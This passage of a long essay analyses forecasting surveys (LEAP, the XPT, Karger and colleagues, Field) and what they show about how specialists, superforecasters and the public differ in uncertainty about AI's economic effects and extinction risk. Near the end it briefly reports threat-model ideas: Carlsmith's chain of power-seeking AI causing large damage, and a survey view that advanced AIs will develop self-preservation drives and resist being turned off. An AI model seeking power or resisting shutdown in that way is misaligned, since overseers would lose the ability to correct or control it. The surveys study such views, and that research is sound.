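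The specialists' written explanations suggest how knowledge could widen a range. Those with high forecasts noted that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, was more than doubling in size every year, and that more driving produces more data, which makes the cars safer. Those with low forecasts replied that engineers have to adapt the cars region by region, down to single intersections, so success in Phoenix is weak evidence that they will succeed in Boston. A person who knows both arguments and can't dismiss either has a reason to give a wide range that someone who knows only that self-driving taxis exist may not see.

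### A comparison that does not depend on the scale

Murphy and colleagues also reported Cliff's δ (delta), the chance that a randomly chosen specialist gives a higher number than a randomly chosen member of the public, minus the chance of the reverse. It avoids the choice between points and ratios because it depends only on which number is higher. If specialists expected more progress but gave ranges of the same relative width, δ should be about equal at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

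For self-driving trips in 2030, the specialists' low estimates are only slightly higher than the public's, but their high estimates are much higher. δ rises from 0.12 at the 25th percentile to 0.26 at the median and 0.35 at the 75th.

Participants also forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2030 would come from drugs discovered with AI. This question is even more informative because the two groups' central forecasts are statistically indistinguishable. The specialists' 25th percentiles tended to be lower than the public's (δ = −0.14), while their 75th percentiles were about the same or slightly higher (δ = 0.056, which could be chance). Specialists therefore seem to allow for a wider range of outcomes than the public, mainly on the low side.

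In the published comparisons for these two questions, δ rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile for every year that participants forecast. The same comparison between specialists and superforecasters shows no consistent rise. For self-driving trips in 2030, δ is 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32, so those two groups expect different amounts of progress but don't clearly differ in how sure they are. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain the contrast, because superforecasters, most of whom earned their title by forecasting geopolitics, resemble the specialists. Practice at forecasting or more time spent on the survey might explain it.

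This evidence also has weaknesses. Cliff's δ doesn't directly measure the width of anyone's range, and it would also change across percentiles if people's low estimates varied more than their high ones. The calculations leave out the weights that Murphy and colleagues use elsewhere to make the sample more representative. They also cover only two questions, though the results are in the same direction as the overall shares of 49% and 37%. Together, these results and the overall shares make it fairly likely that LEAP specialists give somewhat wider ranges than the public for AI progress.

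### Questions that the panel's own opinions will settle

LEAP's best-known question is a poor measure of uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average specialist gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But they had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Someone could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

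Suppose 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if rapid progress came, and 10% would choose it otherwise. A person who gives rapid progress a 5% chance should expect it to get 14% of the votes, since 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 10 = 14. A person who gives it a 50% chance should expect 50%. Their beliefs differ by 45 points but their answers differ by only 36, so the question would understate their disagreement. It could also hide a real difference between specialists and the public if the two groups had different ideas about how panelists vote.

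According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post launching the project, a writer called titotal published a detailed account of the error, and the institute revised both its report and the post. The error does not affect the variance shares of 49% and 37%, because those come only from questions where people gave a range.

In a later LEAP question, from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. The median specialist gave it an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the specialists' typical 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the date were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

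That 26-year range leaves out the possibility that the panel never agrees, or agrees only after 2100. Someone who held all these median views would give a 20% chance (0.8 × 25%) of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their 75th percentile would fall well after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so they were close to the specialists here as well.

On other questions, specialists gave much narrower ranges. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The specialists' typical quartiles were 2028 and 2034, only six years apart. Panelists also forecast when an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, assuming one happens by 2050. Specialists and superforecasters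 both gave a typical 25th percentile of 2031 and a median of 2035.

Specialists can give wide ranges even for the near future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, they forecast how much leading AI companies would be worth per employee in 2026, about a year ahead. Their typical range was $13 million to $21 million, when the latest figure was $14.2 million. The same specialist may therefore seem confident or doubtful depending on the subject, and comparing groups means little unless both answered the same questions. The institute's summaries of these newer surveys mostly give ranges only for specialists, so they provide little evidence on whether the public is more certain.

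### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It took eight hours on average, far longer than a LEAP survey. For the main outcomes, people gave a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile. The range from the 10th to the 90th should contain the outcome 80% of the time, which by itself makes these ranges look wider than LEAP's.

The participants also forecast each outcome under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance software engineers and can finish years of research in months or days. The scenarios don't specify how quickly businesses would adopt AI. On average, superforecasters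 gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, economists 14% and the public 18.1%.

With these answers, Karger and colleagues could split the total variance in two ways at once: into individual uncertainty and disagreement, and into variation within a scenario and variation between scenarios. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the parts were:

- 78.7% from individual uncertainty about growth within a given scenario;
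- 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario;
- 4.9% from individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen;
- 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

Individual uncertainty therefore makes up about 84% of the economists' total, compared with roughly half in LEAP. The difference is probably due mainly to the kind of question. US growth has a long and fairly steady record, which the survey displayed prominently, so most people put their central forecast near 2.5% and expressed their doubts through the width of their ranges. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have stuck too closely to the historical figures. Self-driving taxis have almost no record, and people who extrapolate from a few years of data can arrive at very different central forecasts.

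The study's appendix gives each group's total standard deviation and variance shares, from which we can work out actual widths. Take the AI specialists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050. ("AI specialists" here means industry staff and policy researchers together, and labour force participation is the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one.) The total standard deviation is 6.87 percentage points, so the variance is about 47.1. Individual uncertainty makes up 37.6% of that, or 17.7, and its square root is 4.2 points. Disagreement makes up the remaining 29.4, and its square root is 5.4 points. The same steps give the other figures in this table, all in percentage points:

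| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour force participation, 2050** | | | | |
| Individual uncertainty | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Disagreement | 4.3 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Total spread | 6.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| **GDP growth, 2030** | | | | |
| Individual uncertainty | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Disagreement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Total spread | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
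| **GDP growth, 2050** | | | | |
| Individual uncertainty | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Disagreement | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Total spread | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Individual AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public are equally unsure about labour force participation in 2050. But AI specialists disagree with one another more than twice as much as superforecasters do. Individual uncertainty makes up 38% of the variance among AI specialists and 59% among the public. The share is lower for AI specialists because they disagree more, not because they are surer of their own forecasts.

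Economists give the widest individual ranges on this question, even though labour markets are closer to their field than to any other group's. This is consistent with the idea that specialists know more reasons a forecast could be wrong. Economists may, for example, have considered retirement, immigration and policy as well as AI. But GDP growth in 2050 is also an economist's subject, and individual uncertainty about it is almost identical in all four groups.

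GDP growth in 2030 is the clearest exception to the idea that the public is surer than specialists. The public's forecasts have the largest total spread, with the most individual uncertainty and the most disagreement. Yet the public's median range was 1.0% to 3.9%, almost the same as the economists' 1.0% to 4.0%. A minority of very wide ranges probably accounts for much of the public's extra individual uncertainty, because such ranges raise the average used in the variance calculation but have little effect on the median.

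Karger and colleagues report the same breakdown for median household income, unemployment and the share of wealth that the richest tenth of households own. Together with GDP growth and labour force participation, these make five outcomes, each forecast for 2030 and 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy, have the smallest total spread in eight of these ten cases, and the public has the smallest in the other two. AI specialists have the largest in five, the public in three and economists in two. The ten cases are not independent, since the same people answered all of them, and many of the differences are small. But the results don't support the idea that specialists as a group have the narrowest forecasts. It will take years to find out whether the superforecasters' narrow ranges for 2050 were justified.

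### Incoherent answers and capped forecasts

These widths depend on several steps between what people wrote and what the researchers measured. Karger and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three percentiles, using a bell curve for GDP growth and other shapes for quantities with natural limits. They collected ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. They had to work out the variance for the slow and moderate scenarios, taken together, from the rest:

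V = pVᵣ + (1 − p)Vₛ + p(1 − p)(mᵣ − mₛ)²

Here V is the person's overall variance and p is the probability they give the rapid scenario. Vᵣ and mᵣ are the variance and mean in the rapid scenario, and Vₛ and mₛ are the variance and mean in the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

For some people's forecasts, this equation has no solution. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, expects 6% growth if it happens and 3% growth overall, and gives the overall forecast a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Their mean for the other scenarios must then be about 1.7%. The gap between the two means alone contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 4.3², or about 3.9, to the overall variance, but their standard deviation implies a variance of only 1. Vₛ would have to be negative, which is impossible, so their overall range is too narrow to be consistent with the rest of their forecast.

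Karger and colleagues removed such answers from the breakdown. For labour force participation in 2050, this excluded 42% of the public's answers, 24% of the AI specialists', 8% of the economists' and 5% of the superforecasters'. (Across all outcomes, the main text gives a range of 11% to 21% for economists, while the appendix gives 6% to 16%.) Some of the removed answers may have reflected sensible views that the fitted curves described badly.

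Removing these answers probably makes the public look less sure than it is. An answer fails the test when its overall range is too narrow for its scenario forecasts, so the remaining ranges tend to be wider. The public's figure of 4.2 points in the table covers only the 58% whose answers passed, and the figure for everyone may well be lower. The same could be true of GDP growth in 2030, for which the researchers removed 38% of the public's answers and 7% of the economists'.

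Another adjustment works in the opposite direction for AI specialists. Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% and kept labour force participation between 45% and 70% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. Some specialists forecast growth well above 10%. These limits shrink the measured spread most for groups with many extreme forecasts, so they may hide some of the AI specialists' individual uncertainty, their disagreement, or both. The AI specialists' figures also come from a few dozen people at most, so a handful of different answers could change them noticeably.

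Both adjustments tend to make the public and the AI specialists look alike. The equal widths for 2050 are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that AI specialists are no surer than the public than for the claim that the two groups are equally sure. This counts against the simplest version of the view that familiarity reduces uncertainty, though that view was mostly about disagreement and extinction risk. The equal widths are compatible with the view that people's general outlook matters more than their knowledge, which predicts similar ranges in every group.

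The certainty trough, which implies that people who build AI models will be less sure than committed users of them, is harder to test with these surveys. Both research teams put builders of leading models in the same group as people who apply them, and neither has a separate group for investors or officials who rely on what the builders say. Only 20 of the 76 industry participants in LEAP's first surveys work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

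### Does the field of expertise matter?

Economists agree with one another about long-run growth much more than AI specialists do. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of central forecasts for GDP growth in 2050 ran from 2.0% to 3.0% among economists and from 2.1% to 5.5% among AI specialists. The difference in spread was larger in the rapid scenario, where the middle half ran from 3.0% to 4.5% among economists and from 3.1% to 10.0% among AI specialists.

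The same pattern appeared when LEAP panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The middle half of answers ran from 2.2% to 3.4% for economists, 2.5% to 5.0% for AI specialists and 2.2% to 5.0% for computer scientists. Because the pattern appeared in two samples, it is unlikely to be due to who happened to reply.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' typical range for growth in 2050 ran from 0.4% to 5.0%, slightly wider than the AI specialists' 1.2% to 5.3%. Economists seem to share a starting point, perhaps the fact that US growth has stayed within a fairly narrow band through many earlier inventions, but they seem no more certain than AI specialists that growth will stay there. Some AI specialists start from the same place, while others expect AI to break the historical pattern. The economists' agreement might come from knowing economic history, learning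 the same models in graduate school, or both, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

Murphy and colleagues found little difference between fields in LEAP's broader results, which might seem to contradict this. They compared all six pairs of the four specialist groups on each of 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. So there was no strong sign that economists are sceptical about AI progress or that AI company staff are enthusiastic about it.

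But those tests mainly check whether one group tends to give higher numbers than another. They may find nothing when two groups have the same typical forecast, even if one group's forecasts are far more spread out. This is roughly the case for growth in 2050, where the median economist and the median AI specialist in LEAP's February survey both forecast 3.0%. The tests could also have missed modest differences, since each group had only about 70 to 120 people. And many of the 68 forecasts are different percentiles or years of the same question, so the 408 tests provide much less evidence than 408 independent ones would.

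Researchers also disagree about which kind of expertise would settle disputes over AI's economic effects. Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics, which would make knowledge of AI the most useful. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Among economists, disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the variance for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario will happen made up 0.3%. Even economists who expected the same AI progress disagreed about how quickly businesses would adopt it and how many new jobs would replace the old ones.

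Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario combines many abilities, so two people imagining "rapid" progress could have different machines in mind. Some of the 16.1% may therefore be disagreement about AI. They think the effect is small because people who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

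The 0.3% is also small partly because of how the calculation works. All the variation between scenarios, including individual uncertainty about which one will happen, makes up only 5.1% of the economists' total variance. Even if 14% of economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other 86% certain that it would not happen, their disagreement would have accounted for only that 5.1%, less than a third of the 16.1%. Economists on average expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030, so even total disagreement about which scenario will happen has little effect on the growth forecasts.

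The finding therefore applies to people who expect modest effects even from very capable AI. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten percentage points to growth instead of one, and nothing else had changed, differences between scenarios would have made up about 85% of the total variation. Karger and colleagues note that their survey may not have captured the most extreme views in the AI industry. Cunningham could still be right that the argument among people who hold those views is mostly about AI.

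## How far each group disagrees about extinction risk

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 range from one in 100 billion to nearly certain, and estimates from two people in the same field can differ by a factor of thousands. Economists and AI specialists disagree much less about growth in 2050, mostly choosing numbers between 2% and 6% a year. The fullest set of extinction estimates comes from the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

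### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or specialists from all the fields. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two kinds of team and asked everyone to reconsider, and in the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words, but few changed their minds by much.

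The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by then. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners got cash prizes. A bonus paid in 2100 would be too distant to motivate participants, so for the long-run risks they also predicted what superforecasters and specialists would say, and earned money for getting close. The published risk estimates are mainly people's own beliefs, which carried no reward, so participants lost no money if they gave a careless or dramatic number for 2100.

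"Extinction" in the XPT includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for risks from AI, based on 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

| | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Gap in percentage points | Specialists' median divided by superforecasters' |
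|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 6 |

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of the forecasters may have changed their minds since.

In percentage points, the two groups disagree more about extinction the further ahead they look. As a ratio, they disagree less.

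AI specialists might have given higher estimates of extinction risk simply because they expected powerful AI sooner. The organisers also asked participants to estimate the risk assuming AGI exists by 2070, which helps to test this. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. (The starting medians are lower than in the table because only some participants answered.) The gap therefore narrows from a factor of nine to a factor of six, but widens from about 2 percentage points to 5. These ratios are only rough, because fewer than 25 specialists answered and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Still, most of the relative gap seems to come from disagreement about what would happen after AGI arrives.

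### Inside the groups

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. This spread is visible on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary chart the superforecasters look fairly united, because half of them gave 0.38% or less and their answers cluster near zero.

All but two of the 29 AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty, and their estimates are spread roughly evenly across those three orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in general existential risk are even closer together, with no outliers and estimates that vary by one or two orders of magnitude.

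The order of the groups changes when disagreement is measured in percentage points. Half the superforecasters are within 0.38 points of one another. If the AI specialists' answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, their median would be 3.2%, close to the actual figure, and the middle half would span more than 17 points, from 0.6% to 18%. Even the general specialists, whose answers cluster closely on a logarithmic scale, could be far apart in percentage points, since answers of 1% and 50% differ by 49 points but by less than two orders of magnitude.

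Measured in orders of magnitude, AI specialists disagree much more about the near future than about 2100. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows that their estimates for the next few years range from one in 100 billion to one in ten. General existential-risk specialists, whose estimates for 2100 are close together, are also deeply divided about AI risk by 2030. This looks odd, because people usually know more about the next decade than about the next eight.

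A small difference over dates could produce this pattern. Suppose two specialists both think that a certain kind of AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction soon after it arrived. One expects it around 2060 and the other around 2075, and each describes their doubt about the date with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 15 years. Their estimates would be:

| | Expects it around 2060 | Expects it around 2075 | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
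|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.23% | 0.014% | 17 | 0.2 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.05 | 0.4 |

These two people give nearly the same estimate for the century, but their estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of 17 because an early arrival is in the thin tail of both their curves. So a wide logarithmic spread for 2030 doesn't have to come from deep disagreement about what AI would do.

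Long chains of reasoning can also turn modest differences into large ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate the Forecasting Research Institute lists beside its own, multiplied four probabilities:

- 65% that by 2070 people will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost;
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so;
- 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive to use;
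- 65% that some of the latter will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.

The product is about 14%. A reader who halved each number would get 0.8%, and one who thought each step a tenth as likely would get about 0.001%. XPT teams argued over similar steps, including whether advanced AI would come in time, whether it would share human values and whether people would put it in charge of critical systems. Sceptics added that an AI would have to kill millions of people in remote places, which would take a lot of resources and gain it little. Each extra step on which people disagree can widen the spread of estimates on a log scale. Extinction requires more steps than catastrophe, which may be why the ratio between the groups' medians is larger for extinction.

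### Zeros, outliers and small groups

Some of the measured spread depends on how the analyst treats a few answers of exactly zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted seven among the 163 answers for AI extinction by 2100, six of them from superforecasters. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, because under Bayes' rule odds of zero stay at zero. Grilo supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low".

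Zero has no logarithm, so forecasts of zero must be dropped or replaced before spread can be measured on a logarithmic scale. Dropping them, as Grilo does, makes superforecasters look closer together than they are. Replacing them makes the result depend on the value chosen. If six zeros among 88 answers are counted as one in a quadrillion instead of one in a billion, the group's geometric mean (its average on a logarithmic scale) falls by a factor of 2.6. The interquartile range avoids the problem as long as fewer than a quarter of the answers are zeros, because it uses only the rank of the lowest answers.

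The choice of average makes an even bigger difference. Grilo analysed all participants together, using annual risks. Converted back to a risk by 2100, the median is about 1%, the geometric mean 0.4% and the ordinary mean 9%. A minority of high estimates pulls the ordinary mean up, while very low estimates hardly affect it.

The full range from lowest to highest is an even worse guide, because larger groups tend to have wider ranges. Suppose 3% of people in every group give an astronomically low answer. A group of 88 would then have a 93% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 59% for a group of 29 and 37% for a group of 15. The XPT's groups rank in the same order by range as by size. Measured by the interquartile range and standard deviation of the logarithms, the answers of AI specialists and superforecasters are about equally spread, so much of the contrast between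 eleven orders of magnitude and three comes from extreme answers. The general specialists' close agreement could also be partly luck, since there were only 15 of them.

There is also a reason to doubt that people mean the tiniest numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

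P(extinction) = P(sound) × P(extinction | sound) + P(flawed) × P(extinction | flawed)

A person's argument may imply that the risk of extinction is one in 100 billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 0.1% in that case, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is a million times the original figure. So someone who answers "one in 100 billion" must either be extraordinarily sure of their reasoning or be using the number to mean "no".

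If a very small answer just means "no", we learn little about people's beliefs from the difference between one in 100 billion and one in a million. Treating all answers below one in a million as the same cuts the superforecasters' range from eleven orders of magnitude to about six. Grilo's figures for all participants show a similar range. Without the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end, the answers still run from about one in a million to 37%. The most quoted figure therefore overstates the disagreement, though it remains large.

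### Percentages, odds and rare events

People with a definite opinion may still not know which number expresses it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about AI. As Karger remembers it, her optimistic estimate of the chance of human extinction was about 15%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the specialists. The institute then resurveyed people from the same sample, showing them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as one in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and one in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president,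 and asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million.

The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result can't show how much each contributed. Format alone can matter, because people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who wants to convey that extinction is very unlikely may therefore be content with 1% but find "1 in 100" alarming and choose a smaller number. The same paper notes that frequencies may suit probabilities below 1%, for which percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which the list of examples required.

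The examples probably affected people's estimates a great deal. When the institute removed the rarest ones in later work, several people chose the lowest number still listed. They seem to have been expressing the opinion that the AI risk was as unlikely as anything on the list, rather than estimating its probability. Examples can also raise estimates and make them more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000.

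One in 30 million is not a reliable measure of what the public believes. In another US survey, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, while the most common answer was around 1%. Most people may have no settled estimate.

Karger said in 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tested whether specialists and superforecasters would shift as much. In the comments under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of its employees said that, in their personal view, the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, since most specialists had thought about the risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the odds format lowered the specialists' estimates by four orders of magnitude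 instead of nearly six, their median would be about one in 300,000. Technical knowledge does not protect people from framing effects in general, since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found that AI researchers gave different forecasts when logically equivalent questions were framed in two ways.

In the XPT, specialists and superforecasters gave nearly the same median, about 0.004%, for the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Specialists can therefore give estimates well below 1% when they have something to base them on, such as records of past asteroid impacts. No such records exist for extinction caused by AI. Without them, people may fall back on round percentages, so the agreement about asteroids doesn't rule out a framing effect for AI.

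Grilo also gives spreads for other risks, which help show how much of the disagreement is specific to AI. For each cause, he divided the 95th percentile of the estimated annual risk by the 5th, leaving out zeros. The ratio was about 489,000 for AI, 66,500 for natural causes and 5,760 for nuclear war. People were therefore nearly five orders of magnitude apart even on natural disasters, where the two groups' medians agree and evidence is easiest to find. Much of that spread probably comes from difficulty in estimating tiny probabilities. The AI ratio is only about seven times larger, so the same difficulty could explain a good part of it. The much smaller nuclear ratio suggests that this difficulty may not affect every question equally, though the typical nuclear estimate was also higher than the natural one and so perhaps easier to express.

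Difficulty with small numbers can't explain why some AI specialists say 1% and others 50%, because both numbers are familiar from everyday life. The number format is a serious problem for measuring how sceptical the sceptics are, but a much smaller one for measuring disagreement among people who are worried.

### Who becomes a risk specialist

Who enters a field affects how closely its members agree, as well as how worried they are. If people's estimates of extinction risk were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in a million and 100%, and only those who said 1% or more entered the field, estimates within the field would span a factor of 100, compared with a factor of a million among people overall.

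| | Everyone | People who enter the field |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.0001–100% | 1–100% |
| Middle half | 0.003–3.2% | 3.2–32% |
| Middle half in orders of magnitude | 3 | 1 |
| Middle half in percentage points | 3 | 28 |

Selection alone can make a field look more united in orders of magnitude and more divided in percentage points, even if nobody in it has learned anything. In the XPT, general existential-risk specialists have the narrowest range in orders of magnitude, and AI specialists differ from one another by more percentage points than superforecasters do. Knowledge might also have produced this pattern, but the pattern is not evidence that it did.

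The way the tournament recruited its specialists probably strengthened the effect. The organisers wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks, asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and chose from about 500 applicants. Karger calls the specialists a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months forecasting such questions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Specialists also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that specialists who join and stay in such an unusual project may be more open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. This is only a guess, because nobody measured the participants' personalities.

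Informed sceptics are seldom counted as risk specialists. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for existential risk from AI, reluctantly put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%. Nearly all the XPT's AI specialists gave a figure for 2100 at least 5,000 times as high, while at least a tenth of the superforecasters gave a lower figure than Thorstad's. A panel with several people like him among its specialists would look much more divided, even though its members might know just as much.

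The specialists may still be right. People often enter a field because its arguments persuaded them, and the arguments may have been persuasive because they were good. Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years has probably met most of the sceptics' objections, while many of the superforecasters were new to the subject. Hardly anyone who considers asteroids harmless spends a career tracking them, yet that is no reason to distrust astronomers' calculations, and astronomers can check a predicted orbit against the sky. Risk specialists have no such check on extinction, and the XPT's shorter-term forecasts don't favour them either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. The people most familiar with the arguments are also the most strongly selected, so we can't tell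 from their agreement whether familiarity or selection produced it.

Participants who were better at predicting one another's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk, which seems to count against the highest estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of each group that best predicted what others would say with the fifth that did worst. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the best predictors among superforecasters gave 0.4% and the worst 7%. Among specialists, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that good predictors plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would make their low estimates more credible.

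A more mundane explanation is that many people assume others think roughly as they do. If the true median is 1%, a person who says 0.001% and expects everyone to agree is wrong by about one percentage point, while a person who says 40% and expects the same is wrong by 39. When errors are measured in percentage points, worried people will score worse even if they understand the arguments equally well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) did find that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Superforecasters were better than specialists only at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The fifth of AI specialists with the best predictions had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, but there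 were only five people in that group.

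## Whether learning more about AI changes people's estimates

The specialists in the XPT were more worried than the superforecasters, but they may have been more worried before they learned anything about AI. To find out whether learning changes people's views, some researchers have checked whether people who know more give different answers. Others have had people read or hear an argument and measured whether their views changed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question twice, nine months apart.

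### People who know the safety literature

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) responded, and about two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety concepts included the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values). Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

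People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The opposing view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who leaned towards the tool view wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research.

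Many respondents must have been somewhere between the two camps, though. Their answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. It would have been 2 if half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed.

The link between familiarity and concern was also modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that the risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AIs more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This looks like a stronger link, but fewer than a quarter of respondents knew the concept well enough to count, so the 15% is only three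 or four people.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how many people knew about instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% must have known a little, so at least 37% had heard of the concept. The true share is probably higher, because the 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

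People can also know the idea without knowing the term. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Field's scale may partly measure who has read a particular literature, and some of those people may have read it because they were already worried.

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the correlation. Every average Field reports for their opinions is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and familiarity made no difference among the others, the correlation would still be about −0.16,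 given a plausible spread of answers. Recalculating it without the safety researchers would show how much of the pattern holds among ordinary machine-learning researchers.

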